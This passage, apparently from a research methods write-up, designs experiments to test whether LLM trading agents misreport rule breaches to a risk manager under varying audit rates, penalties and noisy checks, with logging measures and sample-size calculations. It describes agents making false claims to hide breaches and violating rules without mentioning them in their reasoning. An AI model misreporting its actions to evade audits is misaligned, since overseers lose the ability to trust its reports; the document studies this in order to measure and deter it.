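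A trader might also react to the words "audit" and "penalty" without using the numbers. To check for this, the experimenter can also cross the threshold by keeping the audit rate at 0.3 and raising the penalty from 1 to 4, which lowers the expected payoff of a lie from +0.4 to −0.5. If the trader lies less when the audit rate rises but not when the penalty does, it isn't following the expected payoff.

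The same method can test the claim that one spot check deters lying as well as a full audit. At an audit rate of 0.4, a single false claim has an expected value of −0.2 if the audit checks all four claims, but +0.7 if it checks one at random. Traders that calculate expected value should therefore lie under spot checks but not under full audits.

### Checks that make mistakes

Bańka and Chudziak list noisy checks as future work. Errors in the checks can reverse the prediction at a given audit rate. If the risk manager audits 42% of proposals, a lie is worth 1 − 0.42 × 3 = −0.26 when checks are accurate, but 1 − 0.42 × 0.6 × 3 = +0.24 when audits miss 40% of the lies they check. The prompts for the runs with accurate and noisy checks should differ only in the stated accuracy and the listed payoffs.

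The noisy check should also wrongly fail some honest proposals, perhaps 5%. Otherwise, the test would not measure the harm to honest traders or any change in their behaviour after an undeserved penalty. Measuring that change requires runs in which the trader sees the results of earlier audits, so the experimenter should analyse these runs separately from the single proposals.

### What to record

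The log should contain each trade's true figures, the full claims and text, the audit draw, the result of each check and the final decision. The experimenter can calculate the following measures from these records.

- The share of breaches with a false claim that hides them. This is the direct measure of misreporting, and its denominator is the number of chances to lie.
- The share of breaches that the risk manager approves, alongside bad approvals as a share of all approvals. The second figure falls whenever the sample contains more compliant trades.
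- The share of compliant trades that it approves, so that a rule that rejects everything does not look safe.
- Blanks, vague answers and withdrawn trades, since a trader can make fewer false claims simply by claiming less.
- Failed audits by cause, with separate counts for false claims, honest admissions, inconsistent claims and errors in the check.
- Losses on approved trades, including those whose claims were all true.
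- The number of checks and tokens used, so that welfare can include their cost.

Claims and decisions need separate measures because they can move independently. Qwen Plus cooperated more in Seyedin and colleagues' game without becoming reliably truthful.

The trader's written reasoning is also worth keeping, but only as supporting evidence. In tests by Okamoto and colleagues, 1.6% to 7.4% of violations, depending on the model, came with reasoning that never mentioned the rule, and two of the most compliant models had the highest percentages.

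### How many proposals the test needs

To compare two rates *a* and *b*, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each arm needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

independent cases.

| Difference to detect | Cases per arm |
|---|---|
| False claims fall from 50% to 25% of breaches | 55 |
| False claims fall from 5% to 2% of breaches | 590 |
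| Bad approvals fall from 1% to 0.5% of approvals | 4,700 |
| Bad approvals fall from 0.4% to 0.2% of approvals | 11,700 |

The last row shows the difference between Bańka and Chudziak's first two incentive settings. With 1,000 proposals in each, they could reliably have detected a rise from 0.2% only if it reached about 1.3%. Counting false claims about breaches tests deterrence with a much smaller sample, because a trader that follows its payoff should change from lying nearly always to almost never.

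Proposals that share a prompt are not fully independent. If results under the same wording have a correlation of 0.05, then 200 proposals under one wording carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. Spreading the 200 proposals evenly over ten wordings raises that number to about 103, which is enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. The wordings should differ in how firmly they state the rule, and some should include a deadline, because both changed how Okamoto and colleagues' agents behaved.

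A first round might have six audit settings and three LLM traders, with 200 breaches and 200 compliant trades for each combination. That makes 7,200 proposals, compared with the 12,000 used for Bańka and Chudziak's welfare table. The experimenter should write down the predicted pattern for each trader before running anything, and repeat the round on several models.

A larger second round can then estimate how often the risk manager approves bad trades under the best setting. If it approves none of *n* independent breaches, the true approval rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 200 therefore takes about 600 breaches with no approvals, and showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. If the risk manager approves one breach, the experimenter needs about 4,700 in total to support the one-in-1,000 bound.
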